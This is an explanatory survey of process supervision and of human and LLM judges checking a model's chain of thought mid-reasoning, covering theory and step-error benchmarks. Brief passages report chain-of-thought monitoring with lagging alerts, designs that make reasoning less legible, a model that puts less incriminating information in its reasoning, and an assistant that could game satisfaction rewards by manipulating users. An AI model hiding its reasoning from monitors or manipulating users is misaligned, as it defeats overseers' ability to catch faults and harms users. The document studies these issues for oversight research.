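# Human and LLM feedback on a model's reasoning while it is being produced

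## What it means to judge reasoning before it is finished

Large language models usually work through a hard problem in writing before they answer it. Researchers call this writing a chain of thought. A person or a second model can read it as it appears and, before the first model answers, point out a mistake, rewrite a line or stop the work. It is more common to wait for the answer and mark it right or wrong.

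The term "chain of thought" comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked examples, with the reasoning written out, before each new question, and sufficiently large models then wrote out their own reasoning too. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the largest models more than doubled their solve rate. Two of the paper's control tests are relevant to whether correcting the reasoning midway can help. There was no gain when the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, or when it wrote a row of dots in place of an equation. So the answer seems to depend on the words that come before it. This is consistent with how a model produces text. It computes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from all the text before it, including anything an outsider has inserted.

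### Outcome and process

A shirt costs $40, and the shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% tax. The discount is $10, which leaves $30, the tax is $3, and the customer pays $33. Suppose a model writes: "25% of 40 is 8, leaving 32. 10% of 32 is 1. 32 + 1 = 33." The discount and the tax are each $2 too small, and the two errors cancel.

This solution passes under outcome supervision, which is feedback on the final answer only, but fails at the first line under process supervision, which is feedback on the individual steps. A step here means one unit of the text, or one action of an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task), that is small enough for somebody to judge on its own.

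Models do sometimes reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that ended in correct answers and found that two had reached them by coincidence. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example about a man who uses six face masks a day. Asked how many he uses every two days, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12.

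How often a model reaches a correct answer through faulty reasoning depends on its training. Uesato and colleagues measured "trace error", the share of correct final answers whose working contains at least one wrong step. It was 19.8% for a model rewarded only for correct final answers and 11.4% for one trained to imitate human-written solutions. The two models got nearly the same share of final answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3%). The trace error figures are noisy. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both human raters must agree that there is an error, and rises to 31.7% if one rater's objection is enough.

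The general case for supervising process slightly predates these measurements. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an April 2022 post from the research organisation Ought, describes a spectrum of machine learning systems, from those where people break a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning directly to those where developers optimise the whole system on its final results. One of its examples of supervising process is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood the plan and the modules, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. A later discussion, *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, traces the idea mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, by way of the writer Holden Karnofsky, and notes that it is now also called MONA, "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

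Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, then ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison on a natural-language task. Their annotators looked for the first "major mistake" in each solution, a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach a correct solution. After cleaning, the data contained 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, did the same at OpenAI with harder mathematics and far more labels, which they released as the dataset PRM800K. The two groups' labelling rules differ in detail, as the shirt example shows.

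| Step | Sound on its own? | Outcome label | Rule of Uesato and colleagues | Rule of Lightman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of 40 is 8, leaving 32 | No | Correct | Incorrect | Negative |
| 10% of 32 is 1 | No | Correct | Incorrect | No label |
| 32 + 1 = 33 | Yes | Correct | Incorrect | No label |

Uesato and colleagues asked whether the steps so far are correct, so every step after the first major mistake counts as incorrect, even if it is a correct addition. Lightman and colleagues ended the task at the first bad step, so later steps were not judged. Neither rule judges every step separately, although the phrase "feedback on each step" suggests that.

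### The five parts of a scheme

Judging reasoning while it is under way requires five decisions. *Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter list: when, what and how to intervene. Studies that look alike often differ in just one of the five.

The intervention point is where generation pauses for a judge, who may be a person or a model. It can fall after every line, at certain words, or after a plan. In *PLANTAIN* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2025), the model shows a step-by-step plan first and writes the rest once a judge has accepted it. An early pause saves the most wasted work but gives the judge the least reasoning to assess. In the shirt example, the plan would be "take off the discount, then add the tax", which is correct, and both errors come afterwards. More frequent judging can also give worse results. When Uesato and colleagues used a scoring model to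 pick the best candidate at each step, final-answer error was 1 to 2 points higher than when the scoring model picked among finished solutions.

A person judging reasoning live may also see less than the annotators in labelling experiments did. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a reference solution, and Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the correct final answer. A person watching a model work on an open question has neither, so accuracy in labelling experiments probably overstates accuracy in live use. The live judge may not see the reasoning either. In PLANTAIN, the judge gets the user's request and the plan but none of the private thinking behind it. Anthropic tells developers in its documentation that the thinking text they receive from its Claude models is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the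 Responses API* describes the same practice for o3 and o4-mini. A summary of the reasoning on the shirt problem might well read "works out the discount, adds the tax", which is too brief for a reader to find an error.

Even the full text of a model's reasoning may leave things out. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of the reasoning happens in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and that the written steps need not represent it. Some newer designs put less of the reasoning into text. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, explains that a standard reasoning model writes its steps to a scratch pad, and that text passes back through all the layers to produce the next steps. A "looped" design sends the output of one block of layers straight back into the same block, with no writing in between. OpenAI used looping for part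 of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and its researchers told critics they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible.

The judge also needs criteria. Lightman and colleagues required a positive step to be correct and to move the solution forward, and they counted a correct, easily checked step that led nowhere as neutral. Wang and colleagues use two criteria, whether the reasoning is valid and whether it has reached an answer. A plan is judged by whether it serves the request. Two judges who apply different criteria can disagree about the same line without either being wrong.

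The verdict then has to get back to the model, and there are roughly four ways to return it:

- A score. A process reward model, which is a model trained to score each step of a solution, might give the shirt's first line a 5% chance of being correct. Lightman and colleagues multiply such probabilities together to score a whole solution, so one very doubtful line sinks it.
- A comment, such as "check the discount".
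- An edit. In *Deep Interaction* (2026) a person corrects the reasoning text itself and the corrected version guides the next attempt. Here the person would replace the 8 with a 10 and the 32 with a 30.
- A stop, with or without a fresh start. PLANTAIN can add a rejected plan to a list of failures and prompt the model for a different one.

Uptake, the last of these, is the degree to which the model changes its work in response to feedback. A comment leaves the faulty line in the context, and the model may respond with agreement but still continue from $32. An edit removes the line, though the model can still repeat the mistake later.

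A judge can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is a faulty step that the judge accepts, and a false alarm is a sound step that the judge rejects. Their effect on the final answer is not always obvious. Suppose the judge misses the discount error but catches the tax error, and the model corrects its value for 10% of $32 to $3.20. The original total was correct because the two errors cancelled out, so correcting only the tax changes it to $35.20, which is wrong.

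### Four uses and four judges

People collect judgements of steps for four purposes, and only three of them touch work in progress.

The exception is labelling steps for training. The annotator reads a finished solution, and the label affects a later model or a later version of the same one. Most of the well-known human data on reasoning steps is of this sort. In an early phase, though, Lightman and colleagues had labellers intervene live. Labellers chose among candidate steps, or wrote their own when every candidate was bad, and the solution continued from there. Many solutions kept adding reasonable remarks that made little progress, or needed constant human correction, so the team switched to finished solutions. The early phase makes up about 5% of the labels.

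Commenting on a response while the model is writing it is now an ordinary product feature. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* says ChatGPT outlines its approach to longer queries so that the user can add instructions or redirect it mid-response. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes "mid-turn steering", which lets developers send a correction while the model is still working.

A monitor reads the reasoning and raises flags, but doesn't necessarily reply to the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company uses GPT-6 Astra internally, it monitors full trajectories, including the chains of thought that customers see only in summary. For outside users, monitoring runs asynchronously alongside the work, so an alert may arrive after the step that caused it. The overview also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of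 thought.

When a person approves an agent's actions, they judge each step before it is taken. Uesato and colleagues point out that the distinction between outcome and process applies to any sequence of actions, and that their own work deals with reasoning steps only because mathematics problems contain no other kind. A model can take back a wrong line of arithmetic but may be unable to take back an email. OpenAI's guide for GPT-6 recommends that the agent finish all the preparation first and ask for approval at the end, such as before it deploys a change or publishes a site. This gives the person something concrete to judge, but they have to judge all of it at once, late in the process.

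In the simplest case, a person judges the reasoning. People are slow and expensive, but they are the standard against which researchers measure every other judge. The alternatives are all LLM proxies, in which a language model gives the judgement a person would otherwise give, and they replace the person in different ways.

A model trained on people's labels, such as a process reward model, learns from examples which steps people accept. It can only be as good as the labels, and it has learned from one kind of problem. A model prompted with criteria has seen no labels for the purpose. It applies written instructions with the ability it already has, so it may have the same weak spots as the model it is checking. Some critics fit neither description. *REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023) trains its critic on automatically generated errors, and a person can take the critic's place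 at the time of use.

PLANTAIN's judge simulates a user and decides whether a plan suits the person who asked, but it knows only the request. A real traveller who reads a proposed itinerary may remember that she hates early flights and reject it, even though her request didn't mention them. A simulated user's approval of a plan is therefore weak evidence that a real user would have approved it.

### Two aims

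Studies of step-by-step feedback have two aims, which they often mix. One is to improve the answers, and the other is to catch anything a responsible reader would object to in the work, such as a false statement in a lesson or a manipulative tactic, even when the result looks good. In the shirt example, a customer would accept the answer of $33, but a teacher would not let a pupil learn percentages from that solution.

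Ought gave two reasons for judging a system's process instead of its outcomes. First, nobody can wait decades to score the outcome of a long-range forecast or policy decision, so judging the process is the only practical way to get good answers. Second, if developers optimise a capable system on some measure of success, and corrupting that measure is easier than doing the job, the system will eventually corrupt it.

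Uesato and colleagues illustrate the second argument with an assistant that interacts with the same users repeatedly. If its reward is overall satisfaction, it can increase that reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action when it happens, a later shift in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. This removes the incentive to manipulate users, though it doesn't prevent manipulation, and it works only if users rate the action itself. If they rate it by guessing how things will turn out, the reward depends on expected outcomes again.

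In mathematics the two aims mostly coincide, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues make this point about their own results, and add that in other domains an objectionable step may be what produces the high rating. Lightman and colleagues found that process supervision gave better answers than outcome supervision. They called this a negative "alignment tax", the tax being the performance normally lost by using a safer method. They measured how often their reward model picked a solution with the correct final answer. Their claim that process supervision is also safer is a plausible argument rather than a measured result, and they say that nobody knows how far the results apply beyond mathematics.

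Outside mathematics, the aims can conflict. Engineers can optimise a chip layout for power consumption and area without knowing why the winning layout works. But judging each design choice takes detailed expertise, and a judge who lacks it will reject good choices that look strange. Ought similarly conceded that training the whole system end to end can almost always do better on any single metric, but that the parts then no longer make sense on their own.

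## What theory says step-by-step feedback can add

Step labels are expensive, while a final answer is often easy to check. If a learner could work out from final results alone which steps were good, there would be little reason to pay for the labels. Two theory papers on whether this is possible have results that appear to conflict but are compatible, because they rest on different assumptions. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes is nearly as easy as learning from steps. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) proves that outcomes carry almost no information about the early steps of a long process.

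### Learning from totals

Jia and colleagues treat a solution as a sequence of H steps. Each step earns a hidden reward, and the outcome is the sum of those rewards. The learner is given a fixed set of n solutions, with all their steps but only the total reward for each solution. It also has a list of candidate scoring rules, one of which is true, and picks the rule whose step scores add up most closely to the observed totals.

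To see why this can work, imagine a lock with 50 two-way switches and a display that shows how many are in the right position. Someone tries random settings and writes down the count each time. For any given switch, the average count is one higher when that switch is in its right position, and the other 49 only add noise. About a thousand random settings are enough to work out the right position of all 50.

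The theorem bounds the error in predicting how well a new strategy will do:

|estimated value − true value| ≲ H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R|/δ) / n )

Here |R| is the number of candidate scoring rules, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and the steps a solver might take in them, of how often the new strategy takes a step in a situation to how often the old strategy took it there when producing the data. For the lock, C is 2 because random settings put each switch in its right position half the time.

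The hard part of the proof is dealing with errors that cancel. A scoring rule might overrate one step and underrate another by the same amount, as in the shirt problem, and still produce the right totals. Jia and colleagues show that this cannot happen often when many solutions pass through the same situation. Those solutions combine different beginnings with different endings, so errors that cancel in one combination show up in another.

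A language model's reasoning rarely reaches the same situation twice, because the situation is all the text so far. Jia and colleagues concede this when they discuss a method for learning from preferences. If each token counts as a step, C is effectively a ratio between the probabilities of whole solutions. If a better model is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 50 good choices, that ratio is 2^50, or about a quadrillion, and the bound is useless. So the theorem only weakly supports training language models on outcomes alone. It also covers only data collected in advance.

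Jia and colleagues prove that scoring each step by its "advantage", the change it makes to the model's chance of success, always leads to the best strategy if the advantage is measured accurately. They also prove that scoring a step by the success rate itself can lead to a bad strategy. Some automated methods do this by having a model finish the solution many times from a given step and using its success rate as the step's score. Suppose a model starts with a 30% chance of success. Path A raises this to 60% at the first step and leaves it there at the second. Path B opens with an unusual step that lowers it to 10%, because the model usually gets the next step wrong, but the right next step makes success certain. Adding up the success rates gives A 1.2 and B 1.1, so training would favour A, which fails 40% of the time. Adding up the changes gives A 0.3 and B 0.7, so training would favour B.

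### How the signal fades

Emadi asks a narrower question: how many final outcomes does it take to tell whether step t was sound or faulty? The outcome is simply right or wrong. Between step t and the end, later steps can repair an error or introduce a new one, so solutions with a good step t and solutions with a bad one come to look more and more alike. Emadi uses η, a number between 0 and 1, for the largest share of the statistical difference that survives one further step. The number of outcomes needed is then at least

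n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

where ε is the tolerated error and Δ² measures how different the two cases are immediately after step t. The requirement grows exponentially with the number of steps that remain.

Rearranging the formula gives a "critical horizon", the greatest distance from the end at which outcomes can still reveal a step's quality. It is roughly ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η). With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 and about 32 if η is 0.7. More data barely helps, since doubling the number of outcomes at η = 0.9 extends the horizon by fewer than seven steps.

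These figures are illustrations. Emadi confirmed the decay law on artificial ten-state chains built with a known η, but did not measure η for a language model's reasoning. The bound also applies only to a test that uses final outcomes alone. A learner that reads the steps, like the one in Jia and colleagues' theorem, may do better.

Intermediate checks restart the decay, so a step's effect only has to remain detectable until the next check. If every step blurs the signal equally, even spacing is best for the worst-placed step. Emadi compared schedules of three checks on an artificial 20-step chain. Checks after steps 5, 10 and 15 gave a worst-case error of 0.41, against 0.77 when all three came early or all three came late. Checks should be closer together in stretches that blur the signal faster. A 100-step process with a critical horizon of 32 needs at least three checks. For longer processes,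 the number of checks has to increase almost in proportion to the length H (as H/log H), or the amount of data needed grows exponentially again.

The checks don't need to be very accurate. Under Emadi's formula for a process with two states, an inspector who is wrong 10% of the time in both directions keeps 64% of the signal. At η = 0.9, that loss is about the same as from adding four steps. Errors matter less here because the theory is about learning from many solutions, over which an inspector's random mistakes average out. This doesn't apply to someone correcting a single solution as it appears.

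### Do the two results conflict?

Emadi's result does not conflict with Jia and colleagues' theorem, as he says himself. He explains that coverage grows exponentially with length in the processes he studies, so the theorem does not apply to them. He also notes that he studies a different kind of outcome, one that is right only if every step is right.

Ren and Xie (2026) have since shown, in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, that this difference is enough by itself. (Xie also co-wrote the 2025 paper.) When the outcome is a sum over H steps, getting within ε of the best strategy takes on the order of H⁴/ε² solutions with one label each. With a label on every step, the known minimum is on the order of H³/ε² solutions. Outcome labels therefore require about H times as many solutions, but the total number of labels is roughly the same because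 each fully labelled solution has H labels.

When every step must succeed, however, Ren and Xie prove that any method learning from a fixed set of outcomes may need at least 2^(H−2) solutions to get within 1/8 of the best strategy, even when C is only 2. For 50 steps, that is about 280 trillion solutions. If the lock had a bolt instead of a display, a random setting would open it about once in a quadrillion tries, and all the failed tries would look the same. If each switch lit up when it was right, one try would reveal the correct setting.

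Learning from outcomes can be hard even when a problem has few steps. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that gather their own data as they go. They found outcome feedback almost as good as step feedback when some fixed set of data could cover everything the learner might try. But they also constructed a two-step problem where the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with d, the number of unknown quantities in the reward. With step rewards, about d²/ε² attempts are enough to get within ε of the best achievable reward.

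Real reasoning is somewhere between the display and the bolt. A final answer is usually right or wrong rather than a sum, but models do much better than a coin flip at each step and can sometimes repair their mistakes. If it could not repair mistakes, a model that is 99% reliable per step would complete 37% of 100-step problems, which leaves an outcome learner plenty of successes to learn from. At 95% it would complete 0.6%, and at 50% effectively none. The case for labelling steps is therefore strongest for long tasks that the model rarely completes.

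The value of step-by-step feedback also depends on which of the two aims it serves. Emadi's bound limits both how much a step can affect the outcome and how visible the step is in the outcome. With a million outcomes, a step at the edge of the critical horizon changes the chance of a correct answer by at most about 0.05 percentage points, if the later steps stay as they are. Someone who only wants correct answers can mostly ignore one such step, but not all of them at once. In the same way, one switch makes little difference to whether a lock opens if the other switches are random, but all 50 together decide whether it opens. Keeping false statements out of a lesson requires somebody to read every such step, because the outcome won't reveal the error.

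### What a comment can add while the model is working

All of these theorems are about learning from labels. None of them says how much a comment helps a model that is partway through a problem. For that, Wang and colleagues offer an inequality from information theory, which they use to explain why their system Think-with-Me, which pauses a model mid-reasoning for feedback, should work:

H(T | C, F) ≤ H(T | C)

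H( ) now stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and no longer for the number of steps. T is the correct answer, C is the problem and the reasoning so far, and F is the feedback. The inequality means that, on average, uncertainty about the answer is no greater with the feedback than without it. The difference between the two sides is the information F provides about T once C is known, which is never negative.

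The inequality holds for any feedback, even from a judge who is always wrong, since a reasoner who knew this could do the opposite. It also holds for feedback that arrives at the end, so it is not a reason to interrupt the reasoner.

The inequality holds only on average, so a single verdict can increase uncertainty. Suppose a line of reasoning has a 90% chance of being right, and the judge assesses both sound and faulty lines correctly 80% of the time. Before the verdict, the uncertainty about the line is 0.47 bits. If the judge approves, it falls to 0.18 bits. If the judge objects, it rises to 0.89 bits, because the line now has a 31% chance of being wrong. Weighted by how likely each verdict is, the average is 0.36 bits, so the inequality holds.

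An ideal reasoner who had to choose then would keep the line even after an objection, since it is still 69% likely to be right. The feedback reduces the reasoner's uncertainty but changes none of its decisions, so its accuracy stays at 90%. A model that ignores the judge also stays at 90%, while one that obeys every objection falls to 80%, assuming it always repairs a faulty line and always spoils a sound one. The inequality describes only the ideal reasoner, who knows how reliable the judge is and weighs each comment accordingly. A language model may believe a wrong comment or disregard a right one. It may also end up with very low uncertainty about a wrong answer.

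A deeper problem arises when the inequality is applied to mathematics, where the answer to a well-posed problem follows from the question. An ideal reasoner has no uncertainty for feedback to remove, so both sides of the inequality are zero. A real model benefits from a comment because its ability is limited and it has not worked everything out, which the inequality doesn't take into account. The inequality applies more directly when the judge knows something that isn't in the text, as with the traveller who hates early flights. In Think-with-Me, the language model that stands in for a person consults no outside material. It can still spot an error that the first model overlooked, but by doing more work on the same text.

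Besides relying on the inequality, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on solutions interrupted by feedback to train the model to act on the comments it received. This training would have been unnecessary if useful information always led to better reasoning.

### The arithmetic of repeated checks

A judge who is accurate on each step can still disrupt a whole solution. If a judge has a false-alarm rate of 2% per step and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets through a correct 50-step solution without a false alarm is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The other 64% of the time, it interrupts a correct solution. To keep the chance of such an interruption below 5%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% per step.

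Treating false alarms at different steps as independent is a strong assumption. A judge who dislikes a particular notation may object many times in a few solutions and never in the rest. In the extreme case, where the judge objects to every step of some sound solutions and no steps of the others, a 2% false-alarm rate per step interrupts only 2% of sound solutions.

Checking less often also reduces the chance of a false alarm. With ten checks at the same error rate, the chance is 18%, but each check then has to cover five steps and may well be less accurate.

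The damage from a false alarm depends on how the model responds. If the model rechecks the line and keeps it, it loses only a little time. If it abandons a sound line after one false alarm in ten, false alarms will damage about 9.5% of sound 50-step solutions.

Faulty steps are usually rare, so even an accurate judge can raise more incorrect objections than correct ones. Suppose 20 steps in 1,000 are faulty, and the judge catches 80% of them with the same 2% false-alarm rate. It makes 16 correct objections and about 20 incorrect ones, so more than half of its objections are wrong even though it is right about nearly 98% of all steps. A model would be mistaken to accept every objection or to dismiss them all.

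Misses, by contrast, become less likely with repeated looks. A judge who misses 30% of faults would miss the same fault on three looks only 2.7% of the time if each look were independent. But a judge who overlooked a fault because of a misunderstanding will probably overlook it again.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes as the model

The same problem arises between the judge and the model whose work it is checking. Suppose that out of 1,000 steps, the model gets 100 wrong and the judge gives a wrong verdict on 100. The judge is 90% accurate in every row of the table below, and only the overlap between the two sets of mistakes changes.

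| Faulty steps the judge misses | Faulty steps it catches | Sound steps it rejects | Share of accepted steps that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent errors) | 90 | 90 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 8.3% |
| 100 (identical errors) | 0 | 0 | 10% |

The judge in the last row approves every step, so it adds nothing. It would still look very good to an observer because it never raises a false alarm. Average accuracy is a poor way to tell it from a useful judge, since most steps are sound and a judge can score well by agreeing with the model.

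A judge can also miss the same type of error repeatedly. Emadi scored 50 language-model solutions to school word problems with an automatic check on whether the numbers in each step were consistent. Eight solutions reached a wrong answer even though the check passed at least 80% of their steps, and in six of those it passed every step. The check could not detect mistakes in setting up the problem or reading off the final answer. Emadi offers this as an illustration, not a measurement, but a judge that checks only arithmetic would miss such mistakes every time.

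Adding more judges of the same kind does not help much. If each pair of W verdicts has a correlation of ρ, the verdicts are worth W/(1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. Emadi tested this formula on a language model's repeated attempts at the same word problems, where the correlation was about 0.49 and sixteen attempts were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The formula also applies to a panel of judges, and copies of one model probably have highly correlated errors.

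A less accurate judge with different weaknesses can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one. In the example above, a judge that is only 80% accurate but whose errors are independent of the model's would catch 80 of the 100 faulty steps, while the 90% accurate judge in the third row catches 20. The less accurate judge would also raise 180 false alarms instead of 20, so using it is worthwhile only if the model can recheck a sound step without spoiling it. This is one possible reason to have a person review steps even where a language model scores higher on average, but it depends on people and models missing different faults, which we can determine only from data on what each actually misses.

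## How accurately people and language models find faulty steps

To measure what a judge misses, researchers need solutions whose faults are already known. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a set of these that later studies still use.

### How researchers build a test

Zheng and colleagues had twelve open models solve mathematics problems from four public collections, ranging from the school word problems of GSM8K to the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH. Because some models put a break after every equation and others write long paragraphs, another model divided all the solutions into steps of similar size. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics then marked the earliest faulty step in each solution, or declared the solution sound. They counted wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts, and missing conditions or justifications as faults. They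 marked only the earliest fault because later steps can be sound in themselves and still rest on an error, like the correct addition that ends the shirt example.

The finished test has 3,400 solutions. A judge gets a problem and a solution, and must name the first faulty step or report that there is none. Naming the wrong step counts as a failure. Zheng and colleagues compute the judge's accuracy on faulty solutions and on sound ones separately, then combine the two into a score called F1:

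F1 = 2 × (accuracy on faulty × accuracy on sound) / (accuracy on faulty + accuracy on sound)

This is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A judge that approves everything is right about every sound solution and no faulty one, so its F1 is 0, where an ordinary average would give it 50. (Elsewhere in machine learning, F1 usually combines two other quantities, precision and recall.)

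An F1 score doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. A judge with 70% accuracy on faulty solutions and 90% on sound ones scores 79. A judge with those figures reversed gets the same score but objects to three times as many sound solutions. F1 also gives faulty and sound solutions equal weight, so it understates the damage from false alarms when most of the work is sound.

The experts found faulty steps in many solutions with correct final answers, and more often on harder problems. The share was 3.5% on GSM8K, 32.2% on the olympiad collection OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These solutions came from open models from 2024, and newer models may well do better. Still, a correct answer seems to be weaker evidence of sound reasoning on hard problems, where people most need help.

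### Scores in mathematics

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues found that o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, found faulty steps more accurately than GPT-4o or any open model they tried. General models prompted to check the work also beat the process reward models then available, which did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and the competition set MATH. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores on ProcessBench and on its own test of science and logic. The general models in this table all worked through the solution in a chain of thought before giving a verdict.

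| Judge | Type | F1 on ProcessBench | F1 on LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | General model | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | General model | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | General model | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model, mathematics | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | General model | 76.5 | 45.4 |
| VersaPRM | Process reward model, several subjects | 51.5 | 34.1 |

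Stronger judges than these are now available and would probably score higher. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, and Gemini-3.8-flash is one of Google's smaller, faster models.

For comparison, we can roughly estimate a single human expert's score on ProcessBench from how often the experts who labelled it agreed. Three experts labelled each solution, and if they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined until three had given the same verdict. The first three agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions kept in the test, and about 79% of individual verdicts on those solutions matched the final label. The first three agreed on 95.9% of the sound GSM8K solutions. The same calculation across all four collections gives an F1 of about 88 for the average expert.

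That figure overstates the experts' accuracy. Each expert's verdict helped decide the label, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of the five experts agreed. The experts also had a reference solution, because without one they had become hesitant and slow. In 2026, a small commercial model without the reference solution came close to the accuracy of an expert who had it.

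Process reward models usually learn from step labels like these, but may not need them. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained one without labels, using only the probabilities that a language model gave to a plus sign (correct) and a minus sign (incorrect) after each step. It located the first faulty step in ProcessBench solutions up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model did when it scored solutions one at a time. A low score may therefore mean that the tester used a poor method of getting the model's verdict.

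*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on deliberately planted faults. GPT-4o took solutions from PRM800K in which human labellers had approved every step and rewrote them to introduce eight kinds of flaw, such as circular reasoning, a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. A ninth category contains correct alternative solutions. The test has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels, and judges have to assess every step, including those after the first fault. People scored 83.8 and the best model, Gemini-2-Thinking, scored 68.8. These results are from early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how people compare with current models.

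Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.6 on false statements made with great confidence, where people scored 86.1, but only 50.4 on redundant steps, where people scored 80.2. Part of the gap on redundant steps comes from a difference in criteria, because a redundant step isn't false. Lightman and colleagues' labellers would have called many such steps neutral, and a model that learned to look for incorrect steps has no reason to reject them. The labels also contain errors. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found that just over 92% of the rewrites were correct, so even a perfect judge would lose some points.

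### Science and logic

Every judge in the table does much worse on LSR-Ben, which covers biology, physics, chemistry, computer science and five kinds of logical reasoning. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges are weaker outside mathematics. That is probably true of the process reward models trained only on mathematics, whose scores fell by half or more. For general models, some of the drop may be due to the length of the solutions. LSR-Ben solutions average 13.7 steps and ProcessBench solutions 7.1, so a judge has more chances to flag a correct step before it reaches the real fault. Gemini-3.8-flash, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v3.2 all score lowest on deduction and analogy, the two LSR-Ben subjects with the longest solutions (21.1 and 16.6 steps).

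Sun and colleagues also counted false alarms and misses on faulty solutions, shown in the outer columns. The middle column gives the remainder. In this part of the study, the general models gave their verdicts without a chain of thought.

| Judge | Objects too early | Names the right step | Misses the first fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.7% | 40.2% | 18.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 24.3% | 51.3% | 24.4% |
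| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 26.0% | 46.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 16.6% | 26.7% | 56.7% |

GPT-5.5 rarely accepts a faulty solution as correct, but in these solutions it flags a sound step slightly more often than the faulty one. The process reward model accepts more faulty solutions but flags fewer sound steps. The two judges also overlook different kinds of errors, so combining them could help more than if they differed only in strictness. On average, the four best process reward models missed 67% of errors of outside knowledge, while the four best general models missed 29%. GPT-5.5 missed only 11% of statements that contradicted the problem, but 43% of calculation errors. It might have caught more of the calculation errors with room to redo the sums. Allowing it a chain of thought raised its overall score from 50.1 to 58.9, but added less than a point for Gemini-3.8-flash.

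Some of the "false alarms" may be correct. The annotators had bachelor's degrees, and a strong model may see a fault they missed. Zheng and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both found some direct evidence of missed faults: solutions that annotators had approved from start to finish even though the final answer was wrong. They removed these cases, which were under 1% of the total in ProcessBench. But checking the final answer can't reveal a missed fault when that answer is right, and a judge that catches such a fault loses points for it.

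### Noticing a fault and locating it

A judge may realise that a solution has gone wrong without being able to say where. Mittal and Arike (2026) measured the two abilities separately in *C2-Faith*. They took 450 solutions from PRM800K, typically 13 steps long, in which labellers had approved every step. They then had a language model rewrite one step in the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps. The judges were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, all models from 2025.

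When given complete solutions, the judges reported a fault in 88% to 94% of the altered ones but named the right step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported a fault in 40% to 55% of the unaltered solutions. A judge who reports faults in half of all sound solutions would also do so in about half of the altered ones without seeing the planted fault, so the 88% to 94% rate is much weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Naming the right step by luck is much harder, since even a judge who knew that the fault was somewhere in the middle of a 13-step solution would guess correctly only about one time in eight.

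To correct a model's reasoning, a person or model has to know which step is wrong. A person who edits the wrong step damages a sound one and leaves the error in place. If a judge says only that there is an error, the model has to find it itself. Earlier language models were bad at this, though they could often fix an error once shown where it was.

Checking each step as it appears is easier because the judge already knows which step to assess. Mittal and Arike also tested this by showing judges the earlier steps and asking whether the next one followed.

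| Judge | Rejects the rewritten step | Rejects the original, sound step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% |

These false-alarm rates are far above the 2% in the previous section's examples. If o4-mini's errors were independent, it would object at least once in 76% of sound 13-step solutions. When it read complete solutions, it objected to 40% of them. Its false alarms may cluster in certain solutions, or it may be more lenient when it can see where the reasoning leads. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

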